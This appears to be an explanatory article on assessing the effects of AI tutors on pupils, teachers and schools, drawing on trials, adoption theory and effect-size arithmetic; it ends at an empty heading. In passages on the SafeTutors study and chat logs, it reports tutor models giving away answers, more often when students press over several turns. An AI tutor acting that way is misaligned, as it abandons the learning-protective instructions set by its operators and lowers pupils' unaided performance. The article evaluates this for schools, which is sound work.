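# Sociotechnical impact assessment of AI in education: how to analyse effects on learners, teachers and the wider education system

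## What a sociotechnical impact assessment examines

A sociotechnical impact assessment of AI in education is a structured inquiry into what happens to pupils, teachers and schools when a tool such as an AI tutor is used. Assessors ask who may gain or lose, how and by how much, and what to do about it. They start before a school adopts the tool and continue while people use it. A model-level test covers only the software's outputs, for example by measuring how often its answers are wrong or abusive.

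An AI tutor is software that teaches or coaches a learner in conversation. Most AI tutors now run on a large language model, which Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025) define in *Don't Forget the Teachers* as a model trained on huge quantities of internet text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a sequence. By repeating this prediction, the model produces fluent explanations, worked solutions and replies to follow-up questions.

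Developers usually go on to train the model to be helpful. Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, who built Google DeepMind's LearnLM-Tutor, point out in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) that such helpfulness often conflicts with teaching, since a pupil who asks for a homework answer gets it. Makers of AI tutors therefore instruct or retrain the model to withhold answers and offer hints.

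### An accurate assistant and a weaker test score

Accuracy and safety tests of an AI tutor do not show whether pupils will learn more with it. An experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) comes close to isolating this problem. The researchers recruited 667 American adults online for about 15 minutes of fraction problems. Roughly half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant (OpenAI's GPT-5) in a sidebar for 11 of the problems. The researchers had given the assistant each problem and its correct solution beforehand, so wrong answers were hardly an issue. They then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had had access to the assistant solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for those who had worked without it throughout.

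Those participants were paid adults using a general assistant in one short session. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on nearly a thousand high school maths students and two AI tutors built on GPT-4. The first tutor mimicked an ordinary chatbot. Students' grades on practice problems rose by 48% with it, but once access ended, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. The second tutor had prompts designed to protect learning. Practice grades rose by 127%, and the later loss largely disappeared. Because both tutors used the same model, knowing how good GPT-4 is at maths would not have helped a school choose between them.

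AI does not always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students without AI answered 30.6% of questions correctly before a learning session and 56.3% after it. Access to AI added another 7.2 percentage points. Both groups had forgotten some of what they learned by a second session, but the AI group stayed ahead.

An assessment also examines teachers' work separately. Kenney (2026), in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*, reports a poll in which half of teachers said AI had cut their workload, only a third said it had cut their hours, and one in ten said it had added to their workload. The poll concerns AI use generally and rests on teachers' own impressions. Even an AI tutor that makes no mistakes could take up teachers' time if they have to set up the accounts, read the transcripts and work out which homework is the pupil's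 own.

### Where "sociotechnical" comes from

A sociotechnical approach treats a technology and the people, rules and institutions around it as one system, in which each shapes the other. The idea comes from a 1951 study of the "longwall" method in British coal mines by Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner and a fellow there. According to the summary in Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, they described how a change of technology broke up the social structure of the work.

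Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, later gave a more detailed account. Before mechanisation, small self-managing groups of miners were responsible for the whole cycle of getting coal. Longwall working enlarged the scale, gave each man a single task and left coordination to supervisors, who became coercive. Productivity did not rise in step with mechanisation, and absenteeism averaged 20%. But at a new seam in South Yorkshire, Bamforth found that miners had returned to self-managing groups, at a higher level of mechanisation than the earlier groups had. Absenteeism there was low, accidents were infrequent and output was high. Mechanisation therefore did not determine how the miners had to organise their work.

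Trist, Higgin and colleagues, in *Alternative Work Organizations*, later measured this by comparing two coal faces in the same seam that used the same cutting technology. On one, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other, 41 men rotated through the tasks and split a single payment equally. Absence was 20.0% of possible shifts on the divided face and 8.2% on the shared one. Output was 78% of estimated potential on the divided face, after an allowance for its poorer haulage, and 95% on the shared one. A quarter of the time on the divided face went on extra work that one group had made for another, such as clearing coal that the previous shift's loaders had left behind. The study covered only one face of each kind, and Trist and his co-authors treated the result as good evidence of the direction of the effect but weaker evidence of its size. The extra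 work is perhaps the most useful detail for schools, because a tool that saves time for one person can create work for another.

Trist concluded that economic performance and job satisfaction both depend on the fit between people and equipment. He applied the term "sociotechnical" mainly to organisations that depend directly on their equipment for what they produce, and less to those that exist to instil values and norms. He thought hospitals were both. A school seems to be another mixed case, which is one reason to judge an AI tutor on more than test scores.

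### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of thinking to generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video. The paper also draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how components interact as well as how each one fails. Its framework has three layers, each adding context to the one before.

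The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts in isolation. For an AI tutor, an evaluator might check whether it solves the equations on the syllabus, whether its accuracy drops when a pupil writes in Spanish, and whether a determined 13-year-old can get it to produce abusive content.

At the human interaction layer, evaluators study how people interact with the system, since real use often differs from what the designers intended. A school would want to know whether pupils ask the tutor for hints or for answers. In the fractions experiment, 61% of the people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get direct answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification.

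The systemic impact layer covers the institutions around the tool, as well as the wider economy and the natural environment. Some effects appear only at scale. One pupil's AI-assisted homework changes little, but if most pupils hand in such work, teachers and universities can no longer tell from a homework grade what a pupil can do alone. This layer also covers how benefits and losses are distributed across groups of pupils.

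Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and the boundaries between them are gradual. For example, Weidinger and her co-authors discuss cheating under systemic impact, because what counts as cheating depends on who is judging and in what circumstances. Harvey and colleagues class academic dishonesty as a harm of interaction between people and the model. An assessor can examine cheating under either layer but should not leave it out.

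Most research has focused on the first layer. Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI they knew of up to October 2023 and found that few dealt with human interaction or systemic impact. Research on AI in schools has since grown quickly, but little of it can show cause and effect. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a repository of over 800 papers and found 20 with strong causal evidence. None of the 20 was a high-quality study of students in American schools.

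### The steps of an impact assessment

Impact assessment entered American law with the National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, which required federal agencies to set out the likely environmental effects of a major project, and the alternatives to it, before going ahead. The E-Government Act of 2002 applied the same approach to privacy, requiring US agencies to examine the privacy risks of systems that collect personal data before buying or building them. Canada extended the practice to algorithms in 2019 with a directive requiring federal departments to assess automated decision systems before using them. Schools, too, are legally required to carry out an assessment in some cases. All of these assessments take place before the decision is made, while plans can still be changed.

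For an AI tutor, the work runs roughly in this order:

1. Predict take-up, meaning whether, how often and in what way pupils and teachers will use the tool.
2. Map the possible effects, good and bad, with the route by which each would reach a particular group of people. Google DeepMind did this for LearnLM-Tutor.
3. Set the criteria for an acceptable result before any results arrive. Weidinger and colleagues stress that evaluation is never neutral, since somebody has to choose what to measure and what counts as good.
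4. Consult the people affected. When Harvey and colleagues interviewed six providers of education technology and 23 educators, the providers concentrated on faults visible in the model's output, such as toxic or false text. The educators worried more about learning, workload and inequality.
5. Measure the effects at all three layers.
6. Decide whether to adopt the tool, change it, delay it or turn it down. The University of Maryland's provost, according to Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, asked for a trial of the university's own AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. In October 2026 the university was still holding off on a wider release, as Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reported.
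7. Monitor the tool in use. A dam stays much as its engineers left it, whereas a supplier can replace the model behind an AI tutor overnight.

In practice people go back and forth. A teacher may raise a harm in step four that nobody listed in step two.

### Trials, unaided tests and effect sizes

Measurement depends on a few ideas from statistics, including the randomised trial. Barshay describes Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor, which reached 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week did better on the year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. This comparison cannot show whether Goblins helped, because keen pupils may both practise more and score higher. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people, classes or schools by chance to use a tool or not. The groups start out different only by luck, so researchers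 can attribute later differences to the tool.

The protection lasts only while the groups stay intact. In an earlier version of the fractions experiment, the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People with the assistant could meet that requirement by asking it for answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 6 of 191 people from the AI group and 43 of 163 from the control group, which worked without the tool. This probably left the control group stronger. The gap between the groups on the final problems was 17 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the experiment and screened everyone on a pretest taken without help, they lost similar shares of both groups, and the gap was 6 points.

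An unaided test, which learners take without AI, shows what they can do alone. Whether an assessment finds a benefit can depend on which test it uses. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a trial with 153 students learning to write proofs, those with early access to an AI support system scored 2.56 points higher on homework than the others, after adjustment for their earlier homework. On the midterm, which everyone took without AI, they averaged 69.95 and the others 71.52, a difference that chance could easily explain.

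Because tests use different scales, researchers often convert differences into an effect size. They subtract the control group's average from the average of the group with the tool, then divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{tool}} - \text{mean}_{\text{control}}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

In the repeated fractions experiment, the averages were 0.71 and 0.77 and the combined standard deviation was about 0.34, so d = −0.06 / 0.34, or about −0.18. The published figure is −0.20, which differs slightly because the averages printed in the paper are rounded. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.20 would move an average learner from the 50th to about the 42nd percentile. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.36 to −0.03, so the true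 effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. Effect sizes also depend on who is in the sample. A gain of five marks is an effect size of 0.5 in a class whose scores have a standard deviation of 10, but 0.25 in a more mixed class where the standard deviation is 20.

The last idea is the intention-to-treat estimate, the average effect on everyone offered a tool, including those who never used it. The fractions data show why researchers include non-users. Thirty-seven people in the AI group said they had not used the assistant, and they solved 89% of the final problems, far more than the control group. The assistant can hardly have caused that result, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. Excluding them lowers the AI group's average from 71% to about 68%, which increases the apparent harm by half without any change in what people learned.

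An assessment needs to check whether an effect labelled "intention-to-treat" includes all the pupils assigned to each group. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports an intention-to-treat effect of 0.33 in favour of Medly, an AI tutoring platform, among pupils revising for GCSE science exams, which pupils in England take at about 16. But only 644 of the 929 pupils who sat the first test sat the second, and more dropped out of the control group than out of the Medly group. The estimate therefore covers only the pupils who sat both tests and doesn't show how the other 285 would have done.

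If offering a tool doesn't affect students who ignore it, the average effect of the offer (the intention-to-treat estimate) equals the share of students who use the tool multiplied by the average effect on users. In the Maryland study, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues assigned 30 instructors, with 2,379 students between them, to teach with or without the AI tutor. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses the loss was 0.29, with a p-value below 0.10, a looser standard than the usual 0.05. Yet Palmer reports that just 15% of students in the study used the tutor. If they accounted for the whole 0.37 loss, their grades would have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, which is hard to believe of a study aid. Even if the 15% is a share of both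 groups together, so that about 30% of students with access used the tutor, the drop would be about 1.2. Perhaps instructors taught differently once the tutor was available. Participation in the course's online learning system also fell by 0.90 standard deviations, so students may have done less of their ordinary coursework whether or not they opened the tutor. With only 30 instructors, some of the gap may also be due to chance.

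## How schools take up technology, and what that does to its effects

An AI tutor affects learning through the people who use it, and through what others start or stop doing because it is available. An assessor therefore begins by forecasting take-up, which can be very low, as it was in the Maryland study.

Theories of adoption help with this forecast, but each covers a different stage, from a person's first opinion of a tool to how a school has come to use it years later.

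### Asking people whether they would use it

The cheapest way to forecast whether teachers will use a system is to give them a questionnaire. Fred Davis, a researcher in information systems, published the scales for his Technology Acceptance Model in 1989. In the model, two beliefs predict use. Perceived usefulness is how strongly a person believes a system would improve their performance at work, and perceived ease of use is how strongly they believe using it would be free of effort. Davis wrote six statements for each belief, and respondents rated each one on a seven-point scale from likely to unlikely. A version for teachers might include "Using this tutor would help me cover the syllabus more quickly" and "I would find it easy to get the tutor to do what I want".

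Davis tested the scales on 152 users of four computer programs. Ratings of usefulness correlated with people's reports of their current use at 0.63 in one study, and with their predictions of their future use at 0.85 in another. The correlations for ease of use were 0.45 and 0.59. Ease of use added little once he controlled for usefulness, so he suggested that ease matters mostly because people find an easy system more useful. An assessor should therefore expect little use of a tool that people find simple but see no point in using.

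In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh and three co-authors, including Davis, merged this model with seven others into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, or UTAUT. It has four main constructs. Performance expectancy and effort expectancy closely resemble Davis's two beliefs. Social influence is a person's sense that people who matter to them think they should use the system. Facilitating conditions are the equipment and help that the person believes are available. The first three predict whether someone intends to use the system, while intention and facilitating conditions predict whether they do. Age, gender, experience and whether use is voluntary alter the strength of these links. The questionnaire again has several statements per construct, and the researchers compared the answers with computer logs. The model accounted for about 70% of the variation in intention and about half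 of the variation in use.

An assessor using the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT) would ask whether the head of maths backs the AI tutor and whether there are enough charged laptops for lessons. Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) cites a Harvard study of the maths platform DreamBox, in which teachers' and schools' practices explained more of the variation in pupils' use than pupils' own preferences did. A survey of pupils alone would miss much of what determines how much they use a platform.

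Neither questionnaire measures learning. Perceived usefulness is a belief about performance, and it can be wrong. Administrators in Deer Valley, the Arizona district that used the Goblins maths tutor, said on camera "We have to have this", according to *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) by Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the Goblins study. Accelerate adds that a tool people like does not necessarily improve learning.

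Pupils may even accept a tool more readily when it benefits them less. A pupil who wants to finish the homework will find a chatbot that supplies answers more useful and easier to use than a tutor that withholds them. Justin Reich and Jesse Dukes (Phi Delta Kappan, 2025) describe a school district in New York State that was choosing an education-specific AI platform with filters and privacy protections. Five students spoke on a panel at a training day, and all five said they would use ChatGPT whenever possible. The sample is tiny, but the preference is easy to believe.

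Acceptance models are designed to predict use, which seems a reasonable aim because a tool that nobody uses cannot teach anyone. They therefore belong in the forecast of take-up, but a high score should not count as evidence when the school judges whether the tutor works.

### From the first volunteers to the school routine

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers described how new practices spread through a community over time. He called the first 2.5% of people to adopt a practice innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the following 34% the late majority, and the last 16% laggards. He also listed five qualities of an innovation, as people perceive them, that speed up or slow down its adoption. For an AI tutor, an assessor could ask whether it is better than the homework platform the school already has (relative advantage),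 whether it follows the school's order of topics (compatibility), how hard it is to learn (complexity), whether a teacher can try it with one class for a fortnight (trialability), and whether colleagues can see the results (observability).

Teachers who volunteer for pilots are mostly early adopters, so their enthusiasm and their pupils' use are a poor guide to how the other five-sixths of the staff will respond. Teachers may also use a tool less after adopting it, as has happened with planning tools. Rogers criticised his own field for a pro-innovation bias, the assumption that everyone should adopt. Under his categories, a teacher who rightly refuses an AI tutor that lowers grades still counts as a laggard.

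An assessor also learns little from adoption about what people do with a tool. Wanda Orlikowski studied a consulting firm that had installed Lotus Notes, a program for sharing documents and discussions. The firm's consultants competed for promotion and had to bill their hours to clients, so they had little reason to share what they knew and little time to learn the software. Many hardly used it, or used it for email and file transfers. The firm's technical staff, who were used to working together, used the same program to solve problems jointly. In a 2000 paper, Orlikowski distinguished the technology as built from the "technology-in-practice", the pattern that people create through repeated use.

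Holt describes a pupil aged 12 or 13 who was using a maths program. When it asked her to isolate a variable using "the principles of equivalency and inverse operations", she clicked each possible answer in turn, and told an observer that she didn't really know what the question meant. In another class, pupils avoided the explanatory videos because the program counted watching one as a hint and deducted points. A log of minutes spent on the program would have recorded both classes as practising maths, so an assessor needs to observe lessons, or at least read a sample of transcripts.

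In *Tinkering toward Utopia* (1995), the historians David Tyack and Larry Cuban asked why a century of reforms had left American classrooms so recognisable. Their answer was the "grammar of schooling", in which classes are grouped by age, knowledge is divided into subjects, one teacher is in charge of each room, and pupils get marks at the end. Schools tended to keep reforms they could add without disturbing this grammar, and usually dropped those that required a different one or trimmed them until they fitted. Reich and Dukes similarly observe that teachers and pupils typically use technology to replicate what they already do.

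An assessor should ask which existing slot in the school routine the tutor will fill. A product that lets every pupil move at their own pace may well end up as homework or as an activity for pupils who finish early. Emma Brunskill, a computer scientist interviewed in Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026), thinks teachers make little use of maths software with good evidence behind it partly because a lesson is harder to manage when one child is working at grade three and another at grade two than when everybody has the same worksheet. Tyack and Cuban's account suggests that a school should expect less change than the supplier promises, but its weakness for this purpose is that it doesn't estimate how much less.

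### Tools that arrive without a decision

All of this assumes that somebody decides to introduce the tool. Reich and Dukes distinguish adopted technologies, which schools choose, buy and train people to use, from "arrival technologies", which come in without that process. They point out that pupils brought calculators, then phones, and then ChatGPT to school themselves, but never interactive whiteboards. Penuel, in *Responsible Innovation in Designing AI for Education*, uses Reich's distinction to argue that educators and researchers now have to ask what AI in education is for and who should shape it.

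Reich and Dukes interviewed 35 American teachers in the 2023–24 school year and described three ways AI enters schools. Pupils may start using it by themselves. An Oregon teacher, back from a two-year break, eventually worked out that her whole class had switched to Microsoft's search engine because it gave them free access to GPT-4. Teachers may also introduce it themselves, like the English teacher in Washington who told pupils to stop hiding ChatGPT and use it to simplify the abstracts of academic papers. Finally, suppliers add AI features to products that a school approved years ago.

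Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed school principals across the United States and found that AI use had spread quickly, while teacher training, guidance and school policies had lagged behind.

An assessment may no longer be able to treat "no AI" as a realistic alternative. If a school turns down an AI tutor, many of its pupils will go on using a general chatbot at home. The assessment should therefore compare the tutor with what pupils do now, and a survey of existing use should come before any trial. Pupils' own chatbot use also weakens the trial, because it narrows the measured difference between the groups. If half the pupils offered a tutor use it, three in ten of the control group use a chatbot, and both tools have an effect of 0.40 standard deviations on each user, the trial will show a difference of (0.50 − 0.30) × 0.40 = 0.08 standard deviations, which is one-fifth of the effect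 on each user.

### The five-percent problem

Even a tool that a school has bought may go largely unused. Holt describes a "five-percent problem" in studies that report results only for pupils who used a program as its makers recommend. Khan Academy, the maths practice website, studied 99 school districts and found an effect size of 0.26 for pupils who used the site for at least 30 minutes a week, but only 4.7% of pupils did. Holt cites similar studies of DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL, which found effects of 0.14 to 0.22, and says that a similarly low proportion of pupils used those programs as recommended. In some places, though not in the Khan Academy study, the heavy users came disproportionately from richer areas.

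A school that buys a program for everyone needs the average effect on everyone. If 5% of pupils use a tool and gain 0.40 standard deviations, and the rest gain nothing, then

$$\text{average gain} = 0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0 = 0.02$$

An effect of 0.40 would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 66th percentile, and an effect of 0.02 would move them less than one percentile. Multiplying Khan Academy's figures in the same way gives 0.047 × 0.26, or about 0.01.

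Dilution also makes an effect much harder to detect. If pupils are assigned individually, a trial needs roughly 100 pupils per group for the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.40 at the 5% significance level. To detect an effect of 0.02, it needs about 39,000 per group, because the required number grows with the square of the dilution. A small trial with low take-up will therefore usually find no significant effect, even if the tool helps the few pupils who use it.

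The calculation above is probably a little too pessimistic, since it includes no benefit for anyone below the threshold. Brunskill and her co-authors, two of whom work at Khan Academy, analysed about 200,000 of its users, who averaged around six hours a year. Test scores rose roughly in line with use between about 0 and 30 hours, with no sign of the minimum dose that Brunskill had expected, so light users may gain slightly. But this was not a randomised trial, and Brunskill says that other differences between pupils could have affected the result.

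### Why regular users are a poor guide

The same caution applies to Goblins. Barshay puts the lead of its regular users, those who solved at least two problems a week in 2025–26, at 0.11 standard deviations. A lead of this kind has two parts:

$$\text{observed difference} = \text{effect on users} + \text{difference there would have been anyway}$$

Researchers can reduce the second part by comparing pupils with similar earlier scores, but they cannot easily match pupils on motivation or on how organised their teacher is. If the regular users would have finished 0.11 ahead even without Goblins, it had no effect.

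The comparison could also be biased towards understating the benefit, because the district encouraged teachers to use Goblins with struggling pupils, and earlier scores may not fully capture those pupils' difficulties. Nobody can tell from these data which bias is larger. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomised trial.

The take-up figure for Goblins also depends heavily on the threshold the evaluator chooses. Half of the 6,000 pupils reached two problems a week, which suggests that Goblins largely avoided the five-percent problem, but only 6% used the tutor for half an hour a week, the more common recommendation in the industry. An assessor should fix the threshold before seeing the data and ask the supplier for the full distribution of use. Even if the whole 0.11 were a real effect, the average across all 6,000 pupils would be about 0.055 if those below the two-problem threshold gained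 nothing.

The best protection is an intention-to-treat estimate from a randomised trial. *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) reports one for Maths-Whizz, an online program that uses AI to adapt tutoring and exercises to each pupil. The trial covered 63 English primary schools and 10,369 pupils in Years 2 to 5, aged six to ten. Every school received the program for some year groups and used the others as controls. Schools are more willing to join a trial when all of them receive the program. The trial randomly assigned each school to one of two patterns. In a simple version of this design, half the schools would give the program to Years 2 and 4 and the other half to Years 3 and 5, so that each year group had both users and controls.

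The developers of Maths-Whizz recommended that pupils use it for 45 to 60 minutes a week on top of normal lessons, but pupils averaged 32 minutes. Those allocated to the program still made one month's extra progress in maths, an effect size of 0.08, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Maths-Whizz Intelligent Tutoring Programme*. Pupils eligible for free school meals made two months' extra progress (0.14), though this estimate is less secure because it is based on fewer pupils. The 0.08 is an average over all pupils allocated to the program, and by the dilution calculation above, it represents more than six times as much benefit to a school as Khan Academy's 0.26.

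The Education Endowment Foundation, which funded the trial, suggests in *Maths-Whizz Intelligent Tutoring* that longer use might bring more progress. The trial did not test this, because it randomised who received the program but not how long they used it. The foundation also describes the trial as a test under the best possible conditions, with two training sessions for teachers and help in drawing up a plan for each school, so a school that only buys licences should expect fewer than 32 minutes of use.

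The foundation and Accelerate convert effect sizes into "months of progress" differently. The foundation translates 0.08 into one month, whereas Accelerate translates the 0.11 from Goblins into about three. Most of the difference in months comes from the conversion, so an assessor comparing the two results should use the effect sizes.

### Practice without much conversation

A pupil can spend the recommended time on a platform and hardly speak to its AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, ran a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor built into Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. They assigned one or two of the three grades in each school to use it during the daily remedial maths sessions already held for pupils who were behind. The other grades carried on as usual, often with maths software that had no chat-based tutor.

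This arrangement largely solved the problem of access. Pupils in the assigned grades practised for about 30 minutes a week, close to Khan Academy's recommendation. In the second year, 96% of those whose records the researchers could match sent Khanmigo at least one message. Yet the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they had made a mistake. Of the messages, 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

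In January 2026 Khan Academy changed the tutor so that it opened automatically shortly after the page loaded. The researchers detected no change in how often pupils wrote to it. Removing a click made the tutor easier to use, in Davis's terms, but pupils still had to work out what they didn't understand and put it into words.

Maths scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year. The gain per hour of practice was 0.0072 standard deviations, within the range that earlier research had found for Khan Academy without its AI tutor, Khanmigo (0.0047 on average and 0.0086 in the most efficient classrooms). There is therefore little reason to credit Khanmigo with the gain, though it may have contributed.

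The trial also offers a real case of dilution. In the second year the average effect was 0.084, but only 61% of the pupils in the assigned grades were still in the remedial sessions. Dividing 0.084 by 0.61 gives an effect of about 0.14 on those taking part. Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy and runs it, chose 0.14 as the main figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He has an interest in the larger figure, but it is more defensible here than usual, because the other 39% had mostly left after their scores improved, not because they had ignored the program. If those pupils kept some benefit from their earlier practice, though, 0.14 is too high. A district deciding what to buy still needs the smaller figure, because some pupils will always move on.

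Adult supervision can change take-up far more than a redesigned button. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, studied 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India, all of which had access to Khan Academy. Randomly chosen schools also received a member of staff whose only job was to keep the internet connection going, protect the weekly practice time, supervise pupils and match the content to lessons. Use rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation in 31 weeks. This is a gain of roughly 0.024 standard deviations for each of about 21 extra hours, three times the Tennessee figure. The tests and pupils differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The extra time probably does not explain the whole gain, since the staff also changed how pupils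 spent it.

### Five ways to leave the school out

Forecasts go wrong when an assessor studies the software but ignores the setting in which it is used. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe this as an abstraction error. Computer scientists routinely treat a program as a box with inputs and outputs, which helps them build it but is misleading when the question is social. The 2019 paper is about fairness in machine learning, but the five "traps" it identifies also apply well to AI tutors.

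An assessor falls into the framing trap by drawing the boundary of the system too tightly. For example, they might test whether Khanmigo responds well to a pupil's mistake without checking whether pupils tell it about their mistakes at all. In Tennessee, whether pupils did so turned out to matter more.

The portability trap is the assumption that what worked in one setting will work in another. The Indian schools were residential and had a dedicated person in the computer room, so an English day school would gain less than half a standard deviation from the same website.

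The formalism trap is the mistake of replacing a disputed idea with a formula. A supplier could define a fair AI tutor as one that is equally accurate in English and Spanish. Parents may think fairness means more help for children who are behind, or a teacher who will listen when a child says the tutor marked an answer wrongly. Measuring the tutor's accuracy can't settle this disagreement about what fairness means.

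An assessor falls into the ripple effect trap by overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values around it. The fall in Maryland students' participation in their online courses may be an example. UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* suggests writing down both the changes in behaviour that the builders intend and those they do not. For a tutoring tool, the unintended changes might include teachers no longer walking round the room while pupils are on their laptops.

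The last is the solutionism trap, the failure to consider that the best answer may involve no new technology. A school can avoid it by comparing the technology with a non-technical option. The schools in Uttar Pradesh already had the software, and the successful ones gained an extra person. Human tutoring is another option. According to Oreopoulos and Low, tutoring programmes raise scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, but intensive ones often cost several thousand dollars per pupil per year, against roughly $15 for the Khanmigo programme. Many schools could afford tutoring only for a few pupils, so the same dilution calculation applies to it as to the software.

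## Mapping possible benefits and harms

A forecast of take-up tells an assessor who will use an AI tutor and how much. The next job is to work out what that use could lead to. A list of worries such as "cheating", "bias" and "dependence" is easy to write but hard to act on, because it doesn't tell anyone what to look for in a classroom. An assessor gets further by writing each possible effect as a chain of steps from the tool to the outcome, and noting:

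- who would gain or lose, including people who never use the tutor
- each step between the tutor and the outcome
- what would make each step more or less likely
- what somebody could observe to tell whether the step is happening.

Benefits need to be described as specifically as harms. "Personalised learning" describes a product, but the benefit might be that a pupil who gets stuck on her homework in the evening receives a hint, finishes an exercise she would otherwise have given up on, and so does better in the next test. Assessors could, for example, track how often pupils who used to leave their homework half blank now complete it.

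Evaluators have long used charts of this kind, which they call logic models. A standard one has four parts: inputs (licences and training), activities (pupils practise with the tutor), outputs (exercises completed) and outcomes (better scores). Bellwether (2025), an American education non-profit, recommends logic models to schools and developers that are evaluating AI tools. Robinson, in *NEPC Review*, criticises Bellwether for assuming that schools should adopt AI, and argues that such models can leave out local context and unintended harm. Assessors can use the same format to map how a tool might cause harm. Someone other than the supplier should do this, because suppliers have little reason to.

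"Pupils" is usually too broad a group for the map. Bernstein, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Benefits*, reviewed 224 papers on the harms of generative AI in university computing courses. One was an eye-tracking study of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Students who were already doing well did better with it, while struggling students did worse. The average effect across the class could have been near zero, so an assessor who expects a split like this should draw a separate chain for each group.

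### One chain in full

Suppose we worry that the tutor gives answers too readily, so pupils practise less and their unaided scores fall. Writing out each step shows that this also depends on the pupil taking the answer and moving on.

| Step | More likely if | Less likely if | What to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor gives the answer away | The pupil keeps pressing for it | The tutor gives hints and pupils cannot switch this off | Replies to scripted conversations of several turns |
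| The pupil takes the answer and moves on | A deadline is close | A teacher asks pupils to explain their working | Transcripts, especially what the pupil writes next |
| The pupil practises less | The pupil would have solved the problem alone | The pupil would have left it blank | Problems solved without being given the answer, compared with a control group |
| Unaided scores fall | Homework is the main source of practice | Lessons provide plenty of practice in the same skill | A test without AI, compared with a control group |

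An assessor can check the first step without involving pupils. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models as tutors in maths, physics and chemistry. It counts a reply as harmful if the model does thinking that the learner should do. For example, when a student asks whether x = 2 solves 3x + 5 = 20, a safe tutor suggests substituting the value to check, while an unsafe one replies that x = 5 and sets out the working. When asked single questions, one large open model gave away the answer in 37.9% of its chemistry replies, and even the more cautious models did so about 15% of the time.

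The researchers wrote the questions to provoke bad teaching, and most of the models were small or already old, so these figures are not estimates of what an ordinary pupil would get from a current product. The effect of a student's persistence is probably more useful to a school. In the *SafeTutors* category that covers answer-seeking and handing over whole assignments, GPT-5-mini, the newest model tested, failed in 16% to 50% of single replies, depending on the subject. It failed 76% to 90% of the time in conversations where a simulated student pressed harder over five to eight turns. The single-reply and conversation tests used different questions, which may explain some of the rise, but a school that tries one question per topic before buying a tutor could easily miss the problem.

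For the second step, the review by Bernstein and colleagues includes evidence from chat logs. In one introductory programming course, 81% of the prompts in short sessions were direct requests for a solution, compared with 41% in sessions of 12 prompts or more. In another study, half of the students switched off the guardrails to see full solutions, often citing lack of time. A third study found that students asked for solutions more often as deadlines approached. These were university students, but 14-year-olds are probably no more patient. An assessor should therefore read transcripts from the night before homework is due as well as from a supervised demonstration.

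How much practice pupils lose depends on the earlier steps and on what they would have done without the tutor. A pupil might have 20 homework problems a week and ask the tutor about 10 of them. If she would otherwise have solved all 20 and the tutor gives her three answers, she loses 15% of her practice. If she learns that asking repeatedly works and gets eight answers, she loses 40%. But if she would have left those 10 problems blank, she solves 12 problems instead of 10, even when the tutor gives her eight answers. The same transcripts could come from a pupil who is practising less or more than she would without the tutor, so the assessor needs a control group.

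The trial by Bastani and colleagues, described earlier, is the best evidence for the whole chain. The loss on unaided tests largely disappeared when the tutor's prompts protected learning, which is what we would expect if the chain is right. But those prompts may also have improved the teaching in other ways.

Observing each step also helps explain a bad final result. If unaided scores fall but the tutor rarely gave away answers in the transcripts, something else probably caused the fall. The Maryland study, in which few students used the tutor, is a likely example.

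### What suppliers and teachers notice

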